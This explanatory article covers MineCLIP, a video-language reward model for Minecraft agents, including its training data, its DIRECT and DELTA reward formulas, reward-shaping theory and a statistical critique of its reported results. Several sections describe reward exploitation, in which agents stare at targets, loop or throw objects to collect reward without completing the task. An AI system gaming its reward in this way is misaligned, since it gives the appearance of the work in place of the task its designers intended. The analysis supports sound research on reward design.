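# Video-language reward models for open-ended Minecraft tasks

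## Minecraft's task suite and the problem of scoring thousands of tasks

A video-language reward model is a neural network that takes a short clip of an agent's play and a written prompt, such as "shear a sheep", and returns a number for how well the two match. Researchers use that number to train the agent, with a learning algorithm that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Minecraft suits this approach well because the game has no set goal and its players have put years of narrated footage online.

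MineCLIP was the first video-language reward model for Minecraft. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it alongside a simulator and a benchmark of more than 3,000 tasks, but Fan and colleagues trained agents with MineCLIP's reward on only twelve tasks.

### Blocks, tools and the tech tree

A Minecraft world is made of cubes of dirt, stone, wood, ore, water, and lava. The game generates a new landscape for each world, so players usually start in different places. They mostly break blocks, pick up what drops, and either place it elsewhere or craft with it. Crafting turns a fixed set of ingredients into a new item. For example, logs become planks, and planks become a crafting table, which allows more recipes, including those for tools.

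Animals are a resource too. Players can milk a cow with an empty bucket or kill it for beef, and they can shear a sheep for wool or kill it for mutton. Hostile creatures such as zombies and spiders appear at night, and players get hungry over time, so even survival requires gathering some resources.

Minecraft's tech tree is the order in which players must obtain materials. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine gold or diamond (*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, 2025). Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *MCU*, count more than 20 sub-goals in getting a diamond. The tech tree also means that very different projects begin the same way. To make either a gold pickaxe or a diamond sword, a player starts by walking up to a tree, hitting it until a log drops, and picking up the log. A repeatable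 sequence like this (find, approach, act, pick up) is a gathering routine.

### Sparse and dense rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step it receives an observation, which in Minecraft is mainly the picture on the screen, and its policy, the network that chooses actions, assigns a probability to each possible action. A reward function then returns a number. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting slightly less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor just below 1 (Fan and colleagues used 0.99).

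The most faithful reward is often sparse, giving 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other step. But an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and random play rarely completes a task. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), the report on a contest to obtain a diamond, calls success by naive random exploration practically impossible. An agent that never succeeds receives only zero rewards, so it has nothing to learn from.

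A dense reward fills the gap with smaller payments along the way. Fan and colleagues wrote one by hand for milking a cow:

r(t) = 10 × max(d(t−1) − d(t), 0) + 200 × m(t)

Here d(t) is the shortest distance to the cow that the agent has reached so far in the episode, and m(t) is 1 at the step when it collects the milk and 0 otherwise. An agent that moves from six blocks away to one block away earns 50 points for the approach. The reward uses the shortest distance so far, rather than the current one, because otherwise the agent could step back and forth in front of the cow and collect points for every approach.

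Hunting a cow needed a different formula, even though both tasks are short and involve the same animal. A cow runs away when hit, so Fan and colleagues added 5 points for each valid attack, cut the weight on distance from 10 to 1, and reset the shortest distance after every hit to encourage the agent to keep chasing. Both formulas also depend on a simulated laser sensor, which human players don't have, that reports which blocks and creatures lie ahead. Under the benchmark's rules, its readings are privileged information that the agent may not observe.

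Rewards are harder to design for longer tasks. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) rewarded an agent for every item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and found that the reward was still sparse. Human players often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after crafting the iron pickaxe, and there is no reward during that time. The reward could also mislead the agent. The quickest way to earn the reward for cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves the crafting table on the surface, where the agent can't use it to make the next item, a stone pickaxe. Training took 1.4 million episodes for this single chain of items. A later system, Dreamer, also relied on intermediate rewards, and Scientific American reported in 2025 that it needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond. Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes to find one.

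Even experts can get these formulas wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a toy problem in which an agent on a small grid should be fed for as many steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consists of only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

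Booth and colleagues trace part of the problem to the experts rating each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns too much, the agent scores highest by standing at the water and drinking until the episode ends. This example comes from a grid world rather than Minecraft, but the same thing can happen wherever an agent collects reward at every step.

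### What MineDojo contains

Fan and colleagues divide their benchmark into programmatic tasks, whose success the game's internal state can confirm, and creative tasks, which have no simple success test in code. A programmatic task has five parts:

- the goal in English, which serves as the prompt
- written guidance, such as a recipe or a list of steps
- the starting conditions, including the agent's inventory, the terrain and the weather
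- a success function that reads the state of the game and returns yes or no
- a dense reward function, which is optional

Fan and colleagues supplied dense rewards for only a small subset of tasks, citing the great effort needed to write them. The guidance for tasks often came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, but the agents in their experiments did not use this guidance.

The counts below come from MineDojo's documentation, *Benchmarking Suite*, which lists 3,142 tasks. The page for the first software release, *Building Open-Ended Embodied Agents with Internet-Scale Knowledge*, lists 3,131, so slightly lower figures also circulate.

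| Category | Tasks | Example | Built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | stay alive, starting with a sword and some food | 1 per day survived, 100 on success |
| Harvest | 895 | obtain 8 bones in a swamp | sparse, on success |
| Tech tree | 213 | start with wooden tools, craft and use a diamond sword | 1 for obtaining the item, 10 for using it |
| Combat | 471 | fight a husk in the desert with iron equipment | sparse, on success |
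| Creative | 1,560 | build a haunted house with a zombie inside | none |
| Playthrough | 1 | defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss | success is checkable in the game's state |

The first four rows make up the 1,581 programmatic tasks. The playthrough has its own row because it is difficult. Its time limit is 115,200 steps, which MineDojo derived from the roughly eight hours a human player needs, at four actions per second.

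Fan and colleagues generated the 895 harvest tasks by combining every item to collect with every possible starting inventory and world condition (terrain, weather, lighting), then removing impossible combinations, such as farming certain plants in a desert. For example, collecting wool gives four tasks, because the agent may or may not start with shears and may or may not start with a sheep nearby. In the easiest, it only has to recognise the sheep, walk over and shear it. In the hardest, it must first collect the materials for shears, craft them, and then explore until it finds a sheep. The combat tasks similarly combine opponents, equipment, terrain and time of day.

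The count of 895 harvest tasks overstates the number of separate skills involved. All four wool tasks, for example, can end with the same few seconds of play. The suite's design therefore lets an agent reuse some routines across tasks, if it can learn to do so.

Creative tasks have only the first three of the five parts, which are the goal, guidance and starting conditions. Fan and colleagues wrote 216 of these tasks and drew another 1,042 from YouTube, where they searched for playlists of Minecraft tutorials and guides. An annotator first accepted or rejected each video by its title alone, which took a few seconds. For each accepted video, an annotator then saw the full video and its description and edited them into a goal such as "make an automated mining machine". The remaining 302 tasks came from GPT-3, which was asked for new ideas and given some of the existing ones as examples, with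 duplicates then removed.

The quality of the tasks is uneven. Zheng and colleagues found repeats (two entries ask for a nether portal, the gateway to the game's underworld) and a large number of creative tasks that they judge unsolvable even for people. One asks the player to design and build a transport system for "your city", though the agent has no city. They also object that only programmatic tasks are executable. That seems too strong, since MineDojo's documentation shows creative tasks loading through the same command as all the others. However, the creative tasks lack a way to tell whether the agent has succeeded.

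### The case for a learned reward

For many tasks, a success test is easy to write. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark, has 80 tasks, each with an explicit success condition, such as having at least one oak log or at least four oak planks in the inventory. But a condition like this gives a reward only when the task is complete, so it has all the difficulties of a sparse reward. Turning it into a dense reward requires writing new formulas, like the cow formulas, for each new kind of task.

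Creative tasks may lack the simulator data or clear success criteria needed to score them with code. Fan and colleagues classed "Find an ocean" as creative because the simulator does not record where the oceans are in a randomly generated world. A program could scan the terrain chunk by chunk, but they judged that this would take too much computation. For a haunted house, it is hard even to specify what the program should look for. Fan and colleagues regard human scoring as precise, but training requires a score at every step of a very large number of episodes, which is more than people could practically provide.

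A network trained on a large amount of Minecraft video is therefore appealing, because it can score any clip against any sentence. MineCLIP was trained on YouTube footage paired with what the players were saying at the time. The same model handles every prompt, using only what is on the screen, and gives a score at each step, so it provides a dense reward that nobody has to design for each task.

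Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, agree that writing rewards by hand for each task is slow and brittle, and that this limits how far reinforcement learning can scale. But they object to learned reward models and would rather have a language model write the reward as code. Code runs fast and a person can read it, whereas a learned reward model takes a lot of compute to query millions of times and is hard to correct once it goes wrong. They also argue that two agents can fail in quite different ways and get the same score for similarity between video and text.

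Generated code can also fail. In their robot simulations, an earlier code-writing system called Eureka produced a humanoid that threw a package to its destination instead of pushing it as instructed. Code that reads the simulator's state also runs into the ocean problem again. For the harvest tasks, neither approach looks clearly better. For most of the creative tasks, a model that judges from the picture is the more natural option, and the main concern is then the complaint about lumped failures.

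### Two questions about gathering

Agents trained on many such tasks could learn shared routines for gathering resources, since many projects in the tech tree need the same materials, such as logs. Even outside the tech tree, finding and approaching a sheep is much like finding and approaching a cow. But the twelve tasks that Fan and colleagues used are a narrow base for judging whether agents do share routines. Four involve cows and sheep, four are fights with monsters, and the four creative ones are finding a nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. The agents began with any bucket, shears, weapon or shovel they needed, and their set of actions did not include crafting, so no task required them to climb the tech tree.

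The other question is which gathering behaviours the models' errors reinforce. If a network gives a high score to footage of an agent standing in front of a sheep with shears in its hand, training will produce more standing in front of sheep, whether or not the agent collects any wool. Behaviour that gets a high reward but fails at the intended task is called reward exploitation. The policy that drinks forever on Booth and colleagues' grid is a small example.

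The evidence on both questions comes from analysing the reward formulas to work out what would earn a high score, from training runs, from direct tests of reward models against human labels or the game's own state, and from failures that researchers observed in trained agents. It also comes from transfer tests, in which an agent trained on some tasks attempts new ones. Transfer tests give the most direct evidence about shared routines, though an agent can do well on them simply because it has already learned to walk and point the camera.

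## How MineCLIP turns video and text into a reward

MineCLIP, a network of 150 million parameters, outputs a similarity score between a video clip and a sentence, and a separate formula converts these scores into a reward. The choice of formula determines whether an agent earns more reward by finishing a task or by standing in front of the thing the task mentions.

### From YouTube videos to training pairs

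MineCLIP's training data comes from more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. Fan and colleagues searched for channels with phrases such as "Minecraft Guide", listed every video on those channels, and kept those the uploader had filed under Minecraft. They dropped videos that had fewer than 100 views, ran under a minute, or had a title or description that an automatic filter rated as probably toxic. Some transcripts come from the uploaders, others from YouTube's speech recognition or machine translation.

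To get short clips with matching text, the MineDojo team searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items in the game, which gave 640,000 passages. They extended each passage to a random length between 16 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), where 77 is the most the text encoder can read. Then they picked a random moment within the passage and cut out 8 to 16 seconds of video around it. The clips total less than four months of footage, at most about 1% of the collection. MineDojo has released the trained weights and a larger pool of clips that the 640,000 were drawn from, so other researchers can draw a similar sample but not the same one.

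No human labelled these pairs. The method relies on players talking about what they are doing as they do it. They often don't, and later reward models tried to fix this problem. The footage also doesn't show which keys the players pressed, so an agent cannot simply copy their actions, but a reward model can be trained without that information.

### Contrastive training

MineCLIP follows CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One encoder turns a video clip into a vector (a list of 512 numbers), another turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and the dot product of the two vectors measures their similarity. Training adjusts the encoders so that each clip becomes more similar to its own transcript than to the transcripts of other clips.

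The loss function for this is InfoNCE. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, write it out for a later model with the same architecture. If vᵢ is the vector of clip i in a batch and tᵢ the vector of its transcript, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ [ log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ·tᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript for clip i, out of all the transcripts in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the correct clip for transcript i, out of all the clips. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. The loss approaches zero as the probability of every correct match approaches one. Fan and colleagues trained on batches of 64 pairs on each of eight graphics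 processors and went through the whole training set twice.

The incorrect transcripts in each batch come from other, randomly chosen clips, and most are about something else. The model can usually match a clip of a player shearing a sheep to the right transcript just by recognising the sheep, so training does little to teach it to distinguish shearing from standing nearby. This may be why Jiang and colleagues found that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is on the screen, whatever the agent is doing.

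### The encoders

MineCLIP's frame encoder first turns each 160 × 256 pixel video frame into a vector of 512 numbers. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into small square patches and relates them to one another. It started from CLIP's published weights, and training changed only its last two layers. An aggregator then combines the vectors of 16 frames into one vector for the clip. In training, these frames are evenly spaced across the clip. During play, they are the agent's 16 most recent frames, so they may span a different length of time.

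Fan and colleagues built two aggregators. One averages the 16 vectors, which is fast but ignores their order, so a clip of an agent walking up to a sheep gets the same score forwards and backwards. The other is a two-layer transformer that uses attention to weigh the frames against one another and can take their order into account. It is slower, but they judged that it generally gives a better reward. Two small extra layers then refine the output of either aggregator.

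The text encoder is a 12-layer transformer, also from CLIP, and training again changed only its last two layers. It encodes transcripts during training and task prompts during play.

An agent needs a score at every step, so the score must be quick to compute. Because the prompt stays the same throughout an episode, the text encoder needs to run only once. Successive windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so the frame encoder processes only one new frame per step. The policy also uses the frame encoder to process what the agent sees. This saves more computation, but any visual detail the encoder doesn't capture is missing from both the reward and the policy's input.

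### The DIRECT reward and its negative prompts

To compute the reward, MineCLIP compares the latest clip with the task's prompt and with negative prompts, which describe other tasks. For "shear a sheep", the negatives might include "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". The calculation has the same form as the first fraction in the loss, with the N prompts in place of the batch's transcripts. The result is P, the probability that the clip shows the given task rather than one of the others.

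The formula that Fan and colleagues named DIRECT is

r = max(P − 1/N, 0)

The term 1/N is the probability each prompt would get from a blind guess. It is subtracted from P, and negative results are replaced with zero, so a clip gets no reward unless it fits the prompt better than chance. Fan and colleagues also tried using P itself as the reward at every step, but this worked far less well on the animal tasks.

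Because P is a share of a total, it depends on the competing prompts as well as on the clip. In an invented example, a sheep is in view but the agent is not touching it. A model that recognises sheep but cannot predict what the agent is about to do might give 0.40 to "shear a sheep", 0.40 to "hunt a sheep" and 0.10 to each of the two cow prompts. After subtracting the blind guess of 0.25, the agent earns 0.15 per step for having a sheep on the screen.

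Without the two cow prompts, the sheep prompts would get 0.50 each and the blind guess would also be 0.50, so the agent would get no reward for seeing a sheep. It could no longer keep collecting that reward after reaching a sheep, but it would also lose the reward that leads it there, and would have no guidance until it happened to start shearing.

### Why an agent might stare

Fan and colleagues report that agents trained on the raw probability could end up staring at a static object, such as a nether portal, without moving closer or interacting with it.

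To continue the invented example, let P stay at 0.40 while the sheep is merely in view and rise to 0.80 while the agent shears it. With four prompts, DIRECT gives 0.15 per step for looking and 0.55 per step for shearing. The discount factor is 0.99, as in the real experiments. An agent that stares at the sheep for 200 steps collects

0.15 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹) ≈ 13.0

An agent that takes 20 steps to approach and 5 to shear, after which the episode ends, collects

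0.15 × (1 + … + 0.99¹⁹) + 0.55 × (0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99²⁴) ≈ 2.7 + 2.2 = 4.9

Shearing earns almost four times as much reward per step as staring, but it ends the episode, so the agent can earn no more. An agent that keeps staring matches its total after about 40 steps. The agent that drinks forever on Booth and colleagues' grid likewise keeps collecting reward without completing its task.

A large enough bonus for completing the task can make shearing better than staring. The bonus would arrive at the 25th step, where discounting reduces it to 79% of its value, so it must be at least (13.0 − 4.9) / 0.79, or about 10. Even then, the agent would do better still to stare for 175 steps and shear at the last moment. Shearing straight away becomes the best choice only when the bonus reaches about 13.

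Fan and colleagues added a reward for success on the eight programmatic tasks, but not on the four creative ones. They describe this reward only as binary. If that means 1 point, it would be much too small in this example, while the 200 points in their hand-written rewards would be ample.

### DELTA: rewarding the change

The remedy of Fan and colleagues, which they named DELTA, is to reward the change in P since the previous step:

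r(t) = P(t) − P(t−1)

The reward is negative whenever P falls. Without discounting, the sum over an episode of T steps collapses, because each value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(P(1) − P(0)) + (P(2) − P(1)) + … + (P(T) − P(T−1)) = P(T) − P(0)

Only the first and last values remain. If the sheep is in view from the start, 200 steps of staring earn 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, while approaching and shearing earn 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, so shearing earns more without any bonus. Looking away from the sheep and back also gains nothing, much as the hand-written cow reward kept the agent from gaining reward by stepping back and forth.

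DELTA has its own weakness in that the total reward depends heavily on the final clip. If the episode continued after the shearing and P dropped back to 0.40, the agent would lose the 0.40 it had just gained. An agent can therefore complete a task and end up with no net reward if the last 16 frames no longer look like the task.

Fan and colleagues used DELTA only for the creative tasks. They kept DIRECT for animals and monsters because they found it worked well with moving targets. That seems reasonable, since an agent that stands still will soon lose sight of a wandering cow. A moving animal would also make DELTA noisy by changing P for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. They state that DELTA worked better for portals and oceans, but their published comparison of the formulas covers only the four animal tasks, where DELTA did much worse than DIRECT.

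### What potential-based shaping guarantees

DELTA resembles an older technique with a mathematical guarantee. Designers have long added extra rewards to guide an agent and seen those rewards backfire. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

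Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state of the environment. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the task's own reward. They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, whichever Φ the designer chooses. They also proved that any other form of extra reward may change them, unless the designer can make further assumptions about the environment.

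The proof uses the same kind of cancellation as before. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the discounted extra reward over T steps adds up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. In an endless task, the first term goes to zero as long as Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that this includes a state where a time limit cuts the episode off. In both cases, every policy's total shifts by −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

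The table applies each formula to the invented sheep example with a discount factor of 0.99. The last row uses P as the potential.

| Reward | 200 steps of staring | 20 steps of approach, 5 of shearing | Bonus needed for shearing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 13.0 | 4.9 | about 10 |
| DELTA | 0 | 0.33 | none |
| Potential-based, zero at the end | −0.40 | −0.40 | any amount above 0 |

### Where DELTA departs from the theorem

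DELTA leaves out the discount factor, although the agent still discounts its rewards. The effect is easy to isolate:

P(t+1) − P(t) = [γP(t+1) − P(t)] + (1 − γ)P(t+1)

The part in square brackets is potential-based. The remainder is 1% of the raw probability, paid at every step, so DELTA still contains a faint version of the reward that led agents to stare. Added up over an episode, the discounted total is

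(1 − γ) × [P(1) + γP(2) + … + γᵀ⁻¹P(T)] + γᵀP(T) − P(0)

The sum in square brackets is the reward the agent would have received from the raw probability. If every episode runs to the same long time limit, the γᵀ term is small, and DELTA ranks policies in much the same order as the raw probability does. Its advantage on static objects then probably comes from faster learning. A step towards a portal might raise the raw-probability reward from 0.40 to 0.41, while under DELTA the same step would receive 0.01 instead of nothing. Potential-based rewards can also speed up learning. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a proof that, in simple tabular learning, they are equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each state is.

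Leaving out the discount factor also lets DELTA give a positive reward for every rise in P, which suits an agent that is slowly approaching something far away. Müller and Kudenko show that, with the factor included, a small enough rise in a positive potential earns a negative reward. At P = 0.40 and γ = 0.99, for example, the agent would lose reward for any step that raised P by less than about 0.004.

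DELTA also keeps the last value of P, which the theorem requires to be zero. This is why DELTA gives shearing a higher reward in the table, while the potential-based reward is the same for both behaviours.

The 16-frame window is a milder departure from the original theorem, in which the potential depends on the current state, whereas P depends on what the agent saw over the last 16 frames. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states, so the window would be harmless if those frames counted as part of the state. In the experiments, however, the policy receives only the latest frame. Part of each reward therefore depends on frames the policy no longer has, which makes the reward harder to predict and learn from.

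The most serious gap is that the theorem covers rewards added to a task's own reward, and the creative tasks have none. Bahrpeyma classifies a learned reward that stands in for the task's reward as replacement, which the guarantee does not cover. A strictly potential-based reward would be useless here because, with no other reward available, every policy would earn the same return, −Φ(s₀), and the agent would have no reason to choose one action over another. DELTA can guide an agent through a creative task only because it violates the theorem's conditions.

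Fan and colleagues used DIRECT for the programmatic tasks and DELTA for the creative tasks, the reverse of what the theorem would suggest. A potential-based term could safely have supplemented the success reward in the programmatic tasks, whereas the creative tasks had no success reward to protect.

### Training the policy

The policy learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent plays for a while with its current policy, and the algorithm estimates an advantage A for each action, meaning how much better things turned out than expected from that situation. A second network, the value function, supplies the expectation. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

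min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and "clip" limits ρ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If an action worked out well, making it up to 20% more likely improves this score, but going further gains nothing. The limit keeps each update small, since the advantages come from games played with the old policy and become unreliable as the new one drifts away from it.

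Querying MineCLIP at every step takes a lot of computation, so Fan and colleagues added self-imitation, in which the policy also learns to copy its own best past episodes. The algorithm keeps a separate store of episodes for each task. It adds an episode if it succeeded or if its total reward is far enough above the average of those already stored: two standard deviations for animal and monster tasks, half a standard deviation for creative tasks. Every 100,000 game steps, it draws the same number of episodes from each store and trains the policy to make the recorded actions more likely. Successful episodes are the most likely to be drawn, and the chance for the others depends on their total reward. In their experiments, self-imitation made training much more stable and efficient.

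Self-imitation can also entrench a reward model's mistakes. If an episode in which the agent just stares gets an unusually high total reward, it can enter the store, and the policy will then learn to imitate it. On programmatic tasks, giving priority to successful episodes counteracts this, but on creative tasks entry depends only on MineCLIP's scores, and the threshold is lower.

The last addition deals with jerky movement. The agent chooses from 89 actions, 81 of which are camera settings that turn the view by up to 60 degrees in each direction (one leaves it still). If it chose evenly among all 89, it would spend about 90% of its steps on the camera. The resulting video looks very different from the smooth human footage in MineCLIP's training data, and Fan and colleagues found that this considerably reduced the quality of the reward. Jitter also hinders exploration, because some tasks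 require several attacks in a row.

They therefore added a smoothing penalty, which compares the policy's current action probabilities, π(t), with those of the two previous steps:

L = ⅓ × [ KL(π(t) ‖ π(t−1)) + KL(π(t) ‖ π(t−2)) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty discourages the policy from changing its action probabilities between steps, but it doesn't discourage randomness. A policy that gave all 89 actions equal probability at every step would incur no penalty and would still swing the camera about wildly. The published weight on the penalty is only 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.005 or 0.01 for a term that encourages varied actions, so the penalty probably made little difference unless the divergences were enormous.

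## What happened when agents were trained on MineCLIP

Experiments by Fan and colleagues in 2022 showed that an agent can learn to hunt a cow or fight a spider when trained on MineCLIP's reward. They also concluded that agents trained this way perform about as well as agents trained on hand-written rewards, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Later work on Minecraft reward models builds on these experiments, and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) still uses MineCLIP as a baseline.

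### Three groups of tasks and five rewards

Fan and colleagues split their twelve tasks into three groups: four with farm animals, four with monsters, and four creative tasks. Each agent learned all the tasks in one group and received the prompt for the current task as part of its input. There wasn't enough hardware to run many copies of the game for four tasks at once, so the animal and creative agents learned two tasks and then the other two. Between the two stages, Fan and colleagues kept the episodes stored for self-imitation but reset the part of the policy that chooses actions, to encourage exploration.

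They compared five rewards, using the same policy network and learning algorithm for each:

- MineCLIP with the attention aggregator
- MineCLIP with the averaging aggregator, which ignores the order of frames
- a hand-written dense reward
- a sparse reward for success only
- the original CLIP, without any training on Minecraft video

The hand-written and success-only rewards were available only for the eight programmatic tasks. For each reward, Fan and colleagues trained three agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. They tested each agent on 200 episodes of each task. In the animal tasks, cows, sheep and pigs all appeared near the agent, and acting on the wrong animal counted as a failure.

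The table gives the average success rate in percent for three of the rewards, with the spread across seeds after the ± sign.

| Task | MineCLIP (attention) | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
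| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The clearest result is that MineCLIP's dense reward let agents learn the cow tasks without a hand-written reward formula, whereas agents with only the success reward almost never completed an animal task. Those agents did better against spiders, probably because a spider comes to the agent.

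Agents trained with rewards from the original CLIP did worse than agents given no dense reward. They never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, including fighting the spider, where agents trained on the success reward alone had a 47.8% success rate. Training the reward model on Minecraft footage was therefore essential. Fan and colleagues suggest that the original CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's creatures look too different from real animals.

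MineCLIP's main failure was on the sheep tasks. Agents trained with the hand-written reward used the same policy network and succeeded about half the time at shearing, so the network could learn the task and the problem is more likely the reward. MineCLIP may distinguish shearing from hunting less reliably when both clips show a sheep at close range, but the success rates alone can't confirm this.

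With the averaging aggregator, agents succeeded in 6.5% of milking episodes and less than 1% of episodes in each of the other animal tasks. Against zombies, they succeeded in 72.3% of episodes, compared with 47.3% for the attention version. Frame order may matter more when an agent has to chase an animal than when a monster walks up to it.

### Does MineCLIP match hand-written rewards?

Averaged over the eight programmatic tasks, agents succeeded 37.2% of the time when trained with MineCLIP's attention version and 44.6% with the hand-written reward. Fan and colleagues compared the two with a paired t-test, which uses the difference on each task to calculate how likely an average difference at least this large would be if the true average were zero. The test gave p = 0.40, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and they concluded that the two rewards are comparable.

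That conclusion doesn't follow. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a high p-value can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too variable to detect one. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers should first decide how large a difference they would ignore, then check that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

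The published averages give a mean difference of 7.4 percentage points in favour of the hand-written reward, with a 90% confidence interval from 22.9 points in its favour to 8.2 points in MineCLIP's. Anyone claiming the two are equivalent would have to treat a 23-point gap as negligible, even though it is about half of the hand-written reward's average success rate.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the t-test treats the eight tasks as independent. One agent learned all four tasks in a group, so a bad training run could lower several results at once. The enderman task also makes the rewards look more alike than they are, because almost no agent completes it.

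The individual results are uncertain too. Some of the spreads in the full results are too large to be standard errors for three percentages, so they must be standard deviations. For milking a cow, MineCLIP's mean success rate of 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 37.1, would fit two agents that succeeded about 90% of the time and one that succeeded about 12%. The hand-written reward's mean of 62.8% and its standard deviation would fit two agents at about 90% and one at about 6%. The averages are close because each reward seems to have produced two good runs and one bad one, and a different result in one run could have separated them widely.

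Researchers knew about this problem well before MineDojo. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) compares two sets of five training runs on a simulated running task. All ten runs used the same settings apart from the seed, but the average performance of the two sets differed significantly. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that a common method for computing confidence intervals needs at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to be reliable. The three seeds used with MineCLIP are far fewer, though running 100 would take a great deal of compute.

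Fan and colleagues also report that MineCLIP outperformed hand-written rewards by up to 73%. This figure comes from hunting a cow, where the success rate was 48.3% with the hand-written reward and 83.5% with MineCLIP, a relative gain of 73% but an absolute gain of 35 percentage points. With three seeds and such a large spread for the hand-written reward, a t-test on this task alone gives a p-value of about 0.3. MineCLIP's worst loss, on shearing, is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.2.

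MineDojo reports that MineCLIP beat the hand-written reward on three tasks, but that count uses the better of MineCLIP's two versions for each task. The attention version won on two, with a lead of only 1.7 points on milking. The averaging version won on the third, fighting zombies.

A later experiment gives more reason to distrust the differences in success rates between individual tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with the released MineCLIP model under somewhat different conditions. The agents succeeded 11.6% of the time at hunting a cow and 73.2% of the time at shearing a sheep, almost the reverse of the original results.

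### The true success signal

On the programmatic tasks, agents received a reward for success as well as the MineCLIP reward. Every episode that met the game's success condition also went into the self-imitation store, whatever its MineCLIP score.

This is a reasonable way to train an agent, and the hand-written rewards also included a reward for success, but it limits what the comparison can establish. MineCLIP replaced the part of the reward that guides the agent towards a cow and encourages it to interact with the cow, while the game's code still determined whether the agent had obtained the milk. If MineCLIP gave too much reward for standing near the cow, the success reward and the stored successes could partly correct the error.

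None of the five conditions trained agents on these eight tasks with MineCLIP's reward alone. The success rates therefore don't show how well that reward would work on creative tasks, where no code can confirm success and nothing else can correct MineCLIP's mistakes.

### How much the reward formula mattered

Fan and colleagues also used the animal tasks to compare three ways of turning MineCLIP's output into a reward. All three used the attention version of the model, and the table gives average success rates in percent.

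| Task | DIRECT | Raw probability | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

DIRECT's correction for blind guessing may look like a small adjustment, but without it success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to nothing.

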